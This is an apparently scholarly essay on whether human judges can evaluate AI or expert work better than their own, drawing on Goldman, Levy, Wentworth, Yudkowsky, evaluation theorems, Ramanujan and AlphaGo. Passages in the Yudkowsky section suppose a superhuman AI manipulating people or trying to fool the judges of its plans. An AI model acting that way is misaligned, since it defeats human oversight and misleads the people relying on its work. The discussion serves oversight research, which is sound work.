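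Socrates answers that the soul has lived before and that learning is remembering. To demonstrate, he questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy confidently answers four feet. They count and find that this gives an area of sixteen. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

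Socrates now puts four of the original squares together in a block and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square into two halves of two square feet each. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. The boy agrees that the diagonal is the side they were looking for.

A reader who doesn't believe in past lives can still accept the demonstration as an answer to Meno. The boy didn't know which line would work, but he could recognise it because he knew what it had to do and could count. He would have been very unlikely to find it by guessing lengths, because it is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, and no fraction equals that exactly.

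The boy also had a lot of help. Socrates chose the diagram and asked leading questions, and the boy had been just as sure of his earlier, wrong answer of four feet. Socrates himself compares the boy's new opinions to a dream, and thinks the boy would need to answer the same questions many times, in different forms, before he really knew. Meno had asked about virtue, and a definition of virtue can't be checked by counting square feet.

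### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up Socrates' question for a world full of specialists. Two apparent experts disagree, and a novice who can't evaluate the subject, such as a juror listening to rival witnesses, has to decide which of them to believe. Goldman assumes that the novice won't become an expert in time. He considers five kinds of evidence:

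- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- how people who assess experts rate them, including the credentials they hold
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

Only the arguments let the novice inspect any of the work itself. The other evidence is about who produced it, who approves of it, or how earlier work turned out.

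Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can help a novice. Novices who can see that its premises are true, and that they support its conclusion, have direct justification for believing the conclusion. This is hard to get because much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform. If one witness has a rebuttal for everything her opponent says, and he has none for anything she says, jurors who can't evaluate any of her rebuttals can still infer that she probably knows more.

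Such jurors are inspecting the witness more than the argument, and Goldman warns that this is delicate. A quick, smooth reply may come from a witness who has thought about the objection before, or from one who was coached by a lawyer.

Counting the experts on each side is also less useful than it seems. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones. A novice who starts with no idea whether a claim is true should become 80% confident on learning that this expert accepts it. If a second expert, equally reliable, reaches the same view independently, the novice's confidence should rise to about 94%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, it should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that the value of the extra opinion depends on this ratio:

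P(second expert agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is true) ÷ P(second expert agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is false)

If the ratio is 1, the second opinion adds nothing, however reliable the second expert is. If the experts judge independently, the ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The ratio can exceed 1 even if the experts don't work in complete isolation. Someone who hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for problems and finds none has added some evidence. But ten copies of the same AI model that all approve the unemployment plan may add very little evidence.

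Bias can be easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared across a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they are also his answer to Socrates. In 2000, almost nobody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it happens. A statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later, so a novice can discover that somebody keeps being right without understanding how. Novices can judge people who repair cars or air-conditioning systems in the same way. Once novices have identified a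 few experts, they can also give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend.

Goldman relies mostly on methods other than inspection to show how a novice can identify an expert, and he calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". The novice's position is worse with superhuman work. Goldman's juror can hope that other experts know enough to say which witness is right. But if a piece of work is better than anything people can do, every human expert is to some extent a novice, and the other AI systems that might give an opinion may have learned from much the same data.

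The unemployment plan has another problem, because economists disagree about so much. Trubody (2015), in *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, argues that Goldman's advice works well in a field with what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared agreement on fundamentals. People who agree on the rules of football can say who is playing it well, but they would struggle to judge a mixture of golf, tennis and football. Trubody's test case is a 2006 seminar at the International Monetary Fund, where Nouriel Roubini and Anirvan Banerji made opposing claims about whether a global recession was likely. Trubody argues that a layperson in the audience who followed Goldman's advice would either have been unable to choose between them or have ended up worse off.

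### Whether novices can use the evidence

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the problem extends well beyond economics. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he agrees that Goldman has identified good signs of expertise and that people do rely on them, but he argues that using them to settle a serious dispute requires the expertise that novices lack.

Track records can be hard for a novice to judge. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, which is some evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. To check that by comparing mechanics, the driver would have to allow for differences in how and where their customers drive. In harder cases, even the experts disagree about what happened. Levy notes that researchers have linked the recession of 2008 to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra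 cancer deaths, while others have found that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can't rate specialists' forecasts by how many people an economic policy killed if the specialists can't settle that number.

Levy makes similar objections to the other evidence. He expects a well-prepared industry spokesman to come across better in a debate than a genuine expert who isn't a skilled debater. Agreement among experts is valuable evidence only if they are sufficiently independent, but scientists constantly depend on one another, and how much they should varies by field. An outsider who hears accusations of groupthink can't easily tell whether a field's consensus is healthy. Both sides of a long dispute can usually produce people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having been bought.

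Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", a term for experts who pass judgement on questions outside their own field. He argues that if a brilliant physicist is unreliable on epidemiology, there is little reason to expect a layperson weighing up rival epidemiologists to do better. In his view, novices decide whom to trust by extending trust they already have, from a university to its professors or from a journal to its authors. This works if they began by trusting the right institutions, but otherwise it extends their misplaced trust to more people.

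Levy's argument is strongest for the lasting disputes he has in mind. He acknowledges that where a track record is clear and easy to read, people use it and the dispute ends, so his argument doesn't undermine Goldman's eclipse example. But hard-to-verify tasks rarely produce a clear track record, so his pessimism applies to much of the work that people most need to inspect. He also describes well what the minister may do in practice. After hearing that computers have verified the model's mathematical proofs, the minister may extend that trust to its economics. This could easily be a mistake, since AI systems can be far better at one task than at another.

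In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), Nguyen identifies the fields where novices have the most trouble recognising experts. He calls a field a "cognitive island" if people need expertise in it to evaluate its experts. For this to be the case, non-experts must have no test for expertise in the field, and the field must not be linked to another that has such a test. Electromagnetic theory isn't an island, because people who can't follow its equations can still hear whether a radio works. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely islands.

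By this definition the unemployment plan is only partly on an island, because its forecasts can eventually be checked against the facts. But someone also has to decide how much extra inflation would be acceptable in exchange for 100,000 more jobs, and no later statistic will show whether that choice was wise.

Nguyen rejects the conclusion that expert advice is useless in subjects where it takes an expert to recognise an expert, but warns of a "runaway echo chamber". People with slightly mistaken views choose advisers who share those views, become more mistaken by learning from them, and then choose even worse advisers. The same could happen to a minister who chooses among AI systems by how sensible their moral advice sounds.

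### Not knowing which questions to ask

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) applies the argument to AI. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client see that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to be like the client, not knowing what they need, what to ask or what is coherent. He thinks this ignorance will be the main obstacle, and that making the expert more capable does little to remove it.

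His example dates from the time of GPT-3, an early language model. Somebody asks the model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Researchers examine its internal workings and find no attempt to deceive, only a prediction of what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't lying and trusts the answer, without considering whether the model was answering the question at all. But what someone would typically write next has no particular connection with whether the plan is any good.

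Wentworth thinks it matters a great deal that the boss never finds out. Engineers usually improve things by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which they can't do if they don't notice the problem.

Wentworth sees the same problem all over his house. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he predicts that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet, refrigerator or any of his other belongings, he would usually find it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed. The defect would make his life worse, and he would gladly have paid to avoid it. But he didn't know to look for it when he bought the thing, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix it.

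He and Christiano once argued at length about one such product, the single-hose portable air conditioner. It cools the air in front of it and blows hot air out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks into the building to replace the air blown out. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and may never wonder whether the other rooms are getting warmer.

One reader had the opposite experience with household goods, and on learning more about popular products mostly discovered clever features that they hadn't known about and could never have invented. This is a fair reply to Wentworth's pessimism about products, but it doesn't show that inspection is reliable, since buyers who can't see a product's merits aren't judging it well either. If the products are good anyway, that is because of engineers, competitors, reviewers and other customers. The same reader added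 that a purchase can be worthwhile even if the product could be much better. Similarly, a minister might adopt an AI's plan because it is better than the existing policy, without knowing whether the plan is superhuman.

Using a thing doesn't always expose its faults. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth described a project in which 100 workers each make one part and the product fails if any part is wrong. When the product launches and fails, the worker who built the backup connector still doesn't know whether the connector was good, and finding out would be an expensive project of its own.

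### Plans that people can't check

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't inspect the plans they would most want from a superhuman system. He says that a powerful AI considers options people never think of, and that its actions take effect through a real world that people only partly understand. He also argues that a plan people couldn't have made will probably depend on some fact they don't know, so they can't work out everything it will do. He adds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

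Yudkowsky illustrates this with another air conditioner example. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the machine's complete design still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because it depends on laws of physics that nobody then knew. His main worry here is about the human mind, which people understand poorly. He thinks a superintelligence could manipulate someone by a method that would make no sense to them even if they saw it in advance.

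The example supports the claim that inspection takes knowledge. A skilled medieval smith could study every pipe in the drawing and not know which parts mattered. But if somebody built the machine and switched it on, the smith would feel the cold air. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on people having to decide on a plan before they can try it. That is true of some plans, especially those whose failure would be a disaster.

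Yudkowsky also sets a very demanding standard by wanting judges to foresee all of a plan's effects. People constantly approve plans without doing so, including plans by colleagues who know more than they do. A hospital manager who approves a new operating theatre doesn't know everything that will happen in it. Yudkowsky wants a complete understanding because he thinks the AI may be trying to fool its judges, in which case any effect they overlook could be the harmful one. Without that assumption, a judge who understands most of a plan could reasonably accept some risk about the rest.

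### Where the argument is weaker

The features that make work superior may not all be visible in it. Two unemployment plans could be equally well reasoned, and one could be better only because it suits the way employers in this country behave. Even a judge as capable as the author might then pick the wrong one. In such cases the argument overstates the importance of the judge's lack of expertise, because inspection alone can't show which plan is better.

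A judge who can test the work doesn't need to notice the features an expert would. Someone who couldn't cut a key, and has no idea how a lock works, can still judge a key by trying it in the lock. But this tests the outcome. Someone who may only look at two keys in a locksmith's tray faces the problem Socrates described, unless they know the shape of the lock.

The argument also has exceptions within inspection, particularly for bad work, which a weak judge may be able to reject even if they can't pick out the best. The slave boy could see that nine square feet was wrong without knowing the right answer. The minister can reject a plan that spends the same money twice, because one fatal flaw is enough. But to recognise that a plan is superior, the minister would have to understand its merits and be reasonably sure that no flaw outweighs them.

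The claim that the judge lacks the necessary knowledge is the easiest to dispute, because the producer can supply that knowledge. The minister needed one sentence about what employers do when a subsidy stops. Even the smith could learn roughly how the machine moves heat from inside a room to outside, if a patient teacher started from two facts. Wet skin feels cold in a breeze because evaporating water takes heat from it, and air gets hot when compressed quickly. A reader of Wentworth's essay on outsourcing objected similarly that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. Grandmasters have also learned new ideas from a chess program.

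Some explanations make sense only to people who have already learned several other ideas, and a busy minister won't take a three-year economics course. Wentworth warns that the two sides can also believe they have understood each other when neither has. A judge who doesn't know how employers behave can't tell whether the explanation is true, and so has to trust the producer. A good explanation helps most when it gives the judge something to check independently. For example, the smith can wet a finger and blow on it, and the minister can ask for the employment records from an earlier subsidy.

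Finally, knowledge comes in degrees. Levy concedes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out. Wentworth thinks partial knowledge usually helps, and he advises people who want AI to solve alignment to learn more about alignment themselves. The boss in his example would have been more likely to notice the mistake after thinking about ways an AI system can fail other than deception. The argument is therefore sound as a warning that judges become less reliable as they know less of what matters, but it doesn't establish that they fail completely as soon as the producer is better than they are.

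### When to trust a trained eye

Experts often recognise good or bad work without being able to say how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting such judgements. The surroundings must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote the paper together and agreed on both conditions, despite their very different views of such judgements. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting people's errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure.

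Experienced firefighters and chess masters meet these conditions fairly well, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't. Surroundings can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain, so a poker player can learn to judge hands well and still lose many of them. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is right.

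Whether superhuman work meets the conditions depends on the task. Chess has fixed rules and a result within hours, so a player who studies an engine's games can learn which of its strange moves work. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply feedback. Hard-to-verify tasks fail the feedback condition almost by definition. A five-year unemployment plan, for example, gives very slow feedback, and employers, unions and governments all change in the meantime.

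Judges learn what good work looks like mostly from human work, and the regularities they learn may not hold for AI work. An economist may have found that people who discuss a plan's risks carefully have usually thought carefully about the rest of it. That sign stops working if an AI system can write a careful discussion of risks for any plan. A new model may also have different strengths and weaknesses from the last one, so judges may have to keep relearning what to look for.

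Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Policy judges are more likely to get no feedback. Like Manheim's doctors, a minister who rejects every odd-looking plan is never corrected, and may grow more sure that odd plans are bad.

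Judges can improve by practising on cases with known answers. The minister's economists could read the designs of old wage subsidies, predict how each one turned out, and then look up the results. In a few weeks they would get feedback that would otherwise take decades. But people designed all of those subsidies, so the economists would be learning to judge human plans.

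## How far above its own level a judge can see

If knowledge comes in degrees, a judge's ability to recognise superior work should too. A club chess player may see that a grandmaster's move is better than their own without seeing that an engine's move is better still. The questions are then how far above their own level judges can tell better work from worse, and how reliable their verdicts are beyond that point.

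### Yegge's two horizons

The programmer Steve Yegge has described two limits that people reach as AI models improve. Pesce, drawing on Yegge's essay *The Flat Curve Society*, explains that users reach the "demand horizon" when even their hardest problem is too easy to reveal a difference between two models. They reach the "discernment horizon" when the answers become too hard for them to judge.

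Suppose a ministry uses AI only to draft routine letters. It loses nothing by keeping its old model when a better one is available, because the old one already writes good letters. If the ministry asks both models for a plan to reduce unemployment, one plan may be much better, but the minister may still see no difference. The models look equally good to the minister in both cases, but choosing the wrong one hurts the ministry only in the second. Users can get past the demand horizon by bringing a harder problem, but the answers to harder problems are often harder to judge.

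Pesce reports Yegge's prediction that AI progress will seem to flatten for most people and organisations while the best models keep improving. Yegge expects this partly because governments will restrict access to those models and partly because users won't be able to see the improvement. Pesce adds that an organisation can't buy discernment, which takes years of experience in a field. This is only partly true, because a ministry can hire good economists and then judge plans about as well as they can. But it can't hire anyone who judges better than the best economists.

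Yegge also writes, in Pesce's account, that "Superhuman means unverifiable". This is too strong, since a proof checker can verify a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. The claim is more plausible for inspection, but even there it implies that the horizon is a sharp line between answers people can judge and answers they can't. People may be able to see that one answer is better than another without being able to confirm that the better one is right.

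### Grandmasters as examiners

Manheim imagines evaluators in 1970 who want to measure the progress of chess programs. The best-known program, Mac Hack VI, plays decently but can't compete with grandmasters. The evaluators ask grandmasters to grade its moves, or give it positions and see whether it finds the best move. Manheim thinks this would have ranked programs well for decades but stopped working in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later every engine was better than the best human players, and he thinks ratings by humans would have been meaningless.

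How badly the method fails depends on how the grandmasters grade. If they choose a move themselves and mark the engine by whether it agrees, the engine loses marks whenever it finds a better one. If they instead study the engine's move and judge whether it is good, they may recognise some good moves that they wouldn't have found, so their ratings could stay useful for a while after engines had surpassed them. "Meaningless" also seems too strong, since a grandmaster could presumably still tell a top engine from a program that gave away its queen.

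Manheim also makes the more careful claim that a grandmaster who plays against an engine can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly better than people or far better. Losing every game to two engines doesn't show which is stronger, so the engines had to play each other. According to Manheim, this is how people know that chess programs didn't become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

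Outcome tests can have the same problem. Manheim points out that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers but have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

In his example of cancer screening, the better system scores lower than a worse one. Suppose doctors find cancer on 100 of 1,000 scans, and another 20 scans show cancers too early for any doctor to notice. A system that reports only the doctors' 100 cases scores 100%, while one that reports all 120 scores 98% because the extra 20 count as false alarms. A hospital that chose by these scores would buy the system that misses the early cancers.

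### A model of a judge with a ceiling

A simple mathematical model helps to separate these cases. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose every piece of work has a quality q on a single scale. A judge sees quality up to a ceiling c, and anything better than c looks like c. The judge's impression of each piece also contains a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The judge chooses whichever piece makes the better impression. The chance of ranking A above B is then

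Φ((min(qA, c) − min(qB, c)) ÷ (σ√2))

Here min(qA, c), the smaller of A's quality and the ceiling, is the quality the judge would see in A without error. Φ turns the result into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The √2 is there because both impressions contain errors.

Let c be 5 and σ be 1. If the two pieces have qualities 4 and 2, both are below the ceiling, and the judge chooses the better one 92% of the time. If the qualities are 9 and 4, the judge sees a 5 and a 4 and is right 76% of the time. Without the ceiling, the judge would almost always be right. If the qualities are 9 and 7, the judge sees two 5s and is right 50% of the time.

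The judge would also be right 76% of the time if the better piece had a quality of 6 instead of 9. A judge can therefore tell that work is better without being able to tell how much better. That may be enough for a minister who only wants to know whether a new plan beats the existing policy, but not for one who wants to know whether the plan is superhuman or who has to choose between two excellent plans.

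The model also fits Yegge's flattening curve. If successive AI systems produce work of quality 3, 5, 7 and 9, this judge's average ratings will be 3, 5, 5 and 5. The judge will conclude that progress stopped at the second system.

### What more judges can repair

Organisations often deal with unreliable judges by asking several of them. Suppose 25 judges with the same ceiling vote on which piece is better, and their errors are independent. When each judge is right 76% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. But for the pieces of quality 9 and 7, every vote is a coin toss, so the majority is right only half the time, however many judges vote.

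Judges may also mark down excellence they don't recognise, as the minister did by crossing out the gradual end to the wage subsidy. Suppose each point of quality above the ceiling makes the work look a quarter of a point worse. A piece of quality 9 then looks like a 4, and a piece of quality 7 like a 4.5. A single judge chooses the better piece 36% of the time, and a majority of 25 judges chooses it only 8% of the time. Pooling their votes makes the result worse because it cancels out the random errors that sometimes lead a single judge to the right answer.

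The chances of choosing the better piece are as follows:

| Qualities compared | One judge | Majority of 25 | One judge who marks down unfamiliar excellence | Majority of 25 such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 92% | over 99% | 92% | over 99% |
| 9 and 4 | 76% | over 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 and 7 | 50% | 50% | 36% | 8% |

Real judges rarely make independent errors. If half the variance in each judge's errors is common to all of them, even an unlimited number of judges will choose correctly between the 9 and the 4 only 84% of the time.

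One better judge on the panel helps little. Suppose 24 judges have a ceiling of 5 and one has a ceiling of 8. That judge can choose correctly between the 9 and the 7 about 76% of the time, but if everyone has an equal vote, the majority is right only 54% of the time. The panel would do better to let this judge decide, but the others would have to know who the better judge was, which is Goldman's problem of the novice and the experts.

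Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko's study of chess champions pooled the verdicts of a weaker judge. They used the chess program Crafty to rate the moves of fourteen world champions, at least some of whom were stronger players than the program. ChessBase's *Computers choose* defends the method on the grounds that Crafty evaluated more than 37,000 positions, so small occasional errors would cancel out and its evaluations only had to be accurate on average.

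Averaging may not remove Crafty's errors, because they may have come from consistent preferences rather than chance. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* says that this kind of rating probably favours quiet players over those who steer the game into complications. Guid and Bratko's ranking also changed with how far ahead Crafty searched. The same work calls Crafty "clearly inferior" to the champions and says that its ability to rank them "needs to be justified".

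One possible justification is that even champions make ordinary mistakes. A weaker program may detect many of these, and the champion who makes the fewest may well be the best. A judge could then rank players correctly without understanding their best moves. This would work less well for two players who rarely made mistakes the judge could detect.

### How much a weaker judge can save

Evaluators may be able to pay experts for the ground truth on a few hundred answers and have a cheaper judge, often another AI model, mark thousands more. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much this can save when the model being evaluated is at least as accurate as the judge, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

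They first show that using a judge's uncorrected marks can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. Model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. The judge marks both models against its own answers, so on the 20 questions it gets wrong, a model receives a mark for making the same mistake and none for being right. X therefore scores 95 and Y scores 85.

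Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's ranking of models always reverses the true order when each question has two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit these conditions exactly, but the problem still appears. The researchers used Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to rank ten leading models from July 2024. Its ranking was very different from the true one, though not a complete reversal.

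Evaluators can correct for this kind of bias. Suppose a judge passes 85% of a new model's answers. The evaluators get the ground truth for a random sample and find that the judge's pass rate on that sample is five percentage points too low, so they correct the estimate to 90%. The correction is uncertain because it comes from a small sample, so the judge's marks are useful only to the extent that they track the truth from one answer to the next.

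Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and a the share on which the judge's mark agrees with the truth. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. The theorem says that

if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

Even with unlimited marks from the judge, each true label (the ground truth for one answer) is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) true labels used without the judge. Under the theorem's conditions, this is never more than 2, so 500 true labels and a million of the judge's marks can't give a more precise estimate than 1,000 true labels alone.

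The result assumes that each answer is either right or wrong or, in a comparison, better or worse than a rival's. It also assumes that the evaluators randomly choose which answers to label and want an estimate of the model's score that is correct on average. They must also treat the judge as a black box and not use the content of the questions to predict where it will go wrong.

In practice the saving can be much smaller than half. Suppose the new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge approves 810 of the 900 right answers and rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The judge is right about 870 answers, or 87%, a little below the model's 90%. The formula gives a ρ² of about 0.18, so each label counts for about 1.21 labels without the judge. The evaluators would need about 824 labels to match the precision of 1,000, even if the judge marked an unlimited number of answers.

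The judge agrees with the truth 87% of the time, but someone who approved every answer without reading it would agree 90% of the time. The judge's rejections are not very informative either, since 90 of the 150 answers it rejects are right. Whenever a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of the judge's rejections will be wrong.

Dorner and colleagues also checked the limit against data on models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a judge that marked answers right or wrong more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers on another test, the gain stayed below a factor of two for every chatbot. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong increased the gain, but it was still below two when the model was better than the judge.

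The theorem is compatible with Christiano and Leike's argument. If judging a task is much easier than doing it, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model, in which case the limit of two no longer applies. For the standard correction method, the limit is 2 divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to 20 labels. Selecting which answers to label, instead of picking them at random, can also help somewhat, but in the researchers' tests with leading models this also rarely gained more than a factor of two.

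Dorner and colleagues measure a model's average score over many answers, so their theorem doesn't rule out that a weaker judge could recognise one brilliant piece of work. The theorem also applies to human judges, such as online workers who are less accurate than the model they rate. But it assumes that evaluators can get some true labels. They have almost none for five-year unemployment plans, so doubling the value of those labels doesn't help much.

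### What would show the ceiling to be wrong

The theorem doesn't depend on a ceiling, which is an assumption that researchers can test. To do so, they need pairs of works well above the judge's level and a way to know which work in each pair is better. Chess endgames are a good source, because computers have worked out the result of every position with a few pieces on the board. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* describes six-piece endings in which the attacker needs more than 200 accurate moves to force checkmate. Kasparov accepted that people can't solve endings of this kind.

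Researchers could show players two possible moves in such an ending, one that wins and one that only draws, and ask which is better. If players have a fixed ceiling, their accuracy should fall to 50% once the positions are hard enough, and voting should not raise it, however many players vote. Accuracy reliably above 50% on the hardest positions would count against the ceiling, while accuracy reliably below 50% would suggest that players mark down moves they don't understand.

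A softer ceiling would be hard to distinguish from a fixed one. Suppose quality above the ceiling counts at only a tenth of its normal value. The pieces of quality 9 and 7 would then look like 5.4 and 5.2. One judge would choose the better piece only about 56% of the time, but enough judges could detect the difference between the two.

According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), evaluators need about 2.63 ÷ δ² judgments for a 90% chance of detecting a preference between two models at the usual level of statistical significance, where δ is the difference between the win rate and 50%. A win rate of 56% requires about 731 judgments, and a win rate of 76% only about 39. Lee warns that evaluators with too few judgments often take an inconclusive result to mean that the two models are equally good.

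Near-ties are common. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, Lee found that 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 judgments had win rates between 40% and 60%. On a similar site for code, where people could see the results of running the programs, 41% of comparisons were this close. These figures don't show that judges have reached the limit of their ability, because the models in a close pair may be about equally good.

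The fixed ceiling also implies that judges should prefer a 9 to a 4 exactly as often as they prefer a 6 to a 4. If they prefer the 9 more often, they can see some of the extra quality. Researchers could test this outside chess by asking judges to compare transcripts from AI systems whose relative ability the researchers already know. They would have to check that the judges weren't just responding to length or polish, which may correlate with quality in the test but would be a poor guide when someone picks the best-looking of many plans.

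The model's weakest assumption is probably that the ceiling is fixed, since explanations, time and practice can all raise it. A more realistic model would have a different ceiling for each aspect of the work, each depending on how much help the judge had.

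## When human judges met work better than their own

Mathematicians, Go players and physicists have all had to judge work they couldn't have produced. A few cases are documented well enough to show what the judges noticed, what they missed and how anyone found out.

### Ramanujan's letters

In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who had no degree. The letter was full of formulas, almost all without proofs. By the usual account, Ramanujan had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, and both had returned his papers without comment.

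Nobody knows how closely Baker and Hobson looked at the formulas. If they studied them and saw nothing of value, they made a false rejection by inspection. But well-known mathematicians get many letters from strangers, and most of the discoveries claimed in them are worthless, so the two may have dismissed this letter as another of that kind without studying the formulas.

A London professor, M. J. M. Hill, did give a verdict. Ramanujan had told him that

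1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12

and Hill advised him to study a textbook and avoid the pitfalls of such sums. As ordinary addition the claim is absurd, because the total grows without limit. But mathematicians have a consistent way of giving some of these sums a value, and for this one it is −1/12. Hill was right that Ramanujan hadn't justified the formula, but he seems to have missed that there was anything in it.

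Hardy recognised some of the formulas in his letter and managed to prove others, with more trouble than he expected. A few were beyond him, including this one, in which the fraction on the left continues forever:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2π) ÷ (1 + e^(−4π) ÷ (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5) ÷ 2) − (1 + √5) ÷ 2) × e^(2π/5)

In a 1936 lecture, G. H. Hardy recalled that some of the formulas Ramanujan had sent him "defeated me completely". He had decided that they must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He had also considered whether Ramanujan was a fraud, but concluded that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

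This is probably the most famous success of inspection, but Hardy had more evidence than the formulas' appearance. He could prove some of them, which gave Ramanujan a short track record within the same letter. The continued fraction is also easy to test, since anyone with a table of exponentials can calculate that both sides are about 0.998136. A made-up formula would be very unlikely to agree so closely by accident. G. N. Watson published a proof in 1929.

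The letter also contained a false formula that passes the same kind of test. If 1 ÷ (1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) is written out in powers of x, it begins 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴. Ramanujan claimed that the number in front of xⁿ is always the whole number nearest to

(cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n) ÷ (π√n)) ÷ 4n

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from exponentials. This gives the right number for every n from 1 to 10. For n = 21 it gives 9,903, and the right number is 9,904.

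By Hardy's argument, this formula should have been true too, since inventing it took plenty of imagination. Hardy still counted it as evidence of Ramanujan's powers, and improving on it led to their joint work on the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum. So his argument worked well for judging Ramanujan's ability, but less well for judging whether any single formula was true.

### Move 37

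In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Go players had usually avoided that move so early in a game because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge.

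Michael Redmond, who held the top professional rank and was commentating in English, first took the move for a transmission error, according to the essay *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. A poster in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen comments that the leading Chinese player Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and wondered whether it was this one. Fan Hui, the European champion, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the stone worked with the 18 that AlphaGo had already played. He had lost five games to the program the previous October and had advised DeepMind since, so he had unusual practice at reading its play.

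Opinion changed within a day. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Redmond called the game "beautiful" and "innovative". Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, explained that the stone made sense of an earlier move that had seemed premature, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. But by then everyone knew that AlphaGo had won, so it is hard to tell how much their judgments were based on the move itself and how much on the result.

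AlphaGo's often-quoted estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37 measures how unusual the move was, not how good. AlphaGo had learned from human games which moves people tend to play. Its search began with those moves, but it could override this preference if it found something better, according to an interview published by the University of Toronto. Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win it. Since a person found that move, the figure doesn't show that a move is beyond human reach.

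AlphaGo judged moves by its estimated chance of winning. According to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, as reported in the American Go E-Journal, this estimate showed AlphaGo heading for victory from about halfway through the second game, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* adds that one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, so the move didn't win the game by itself. The essay also asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could verify these human opinions.

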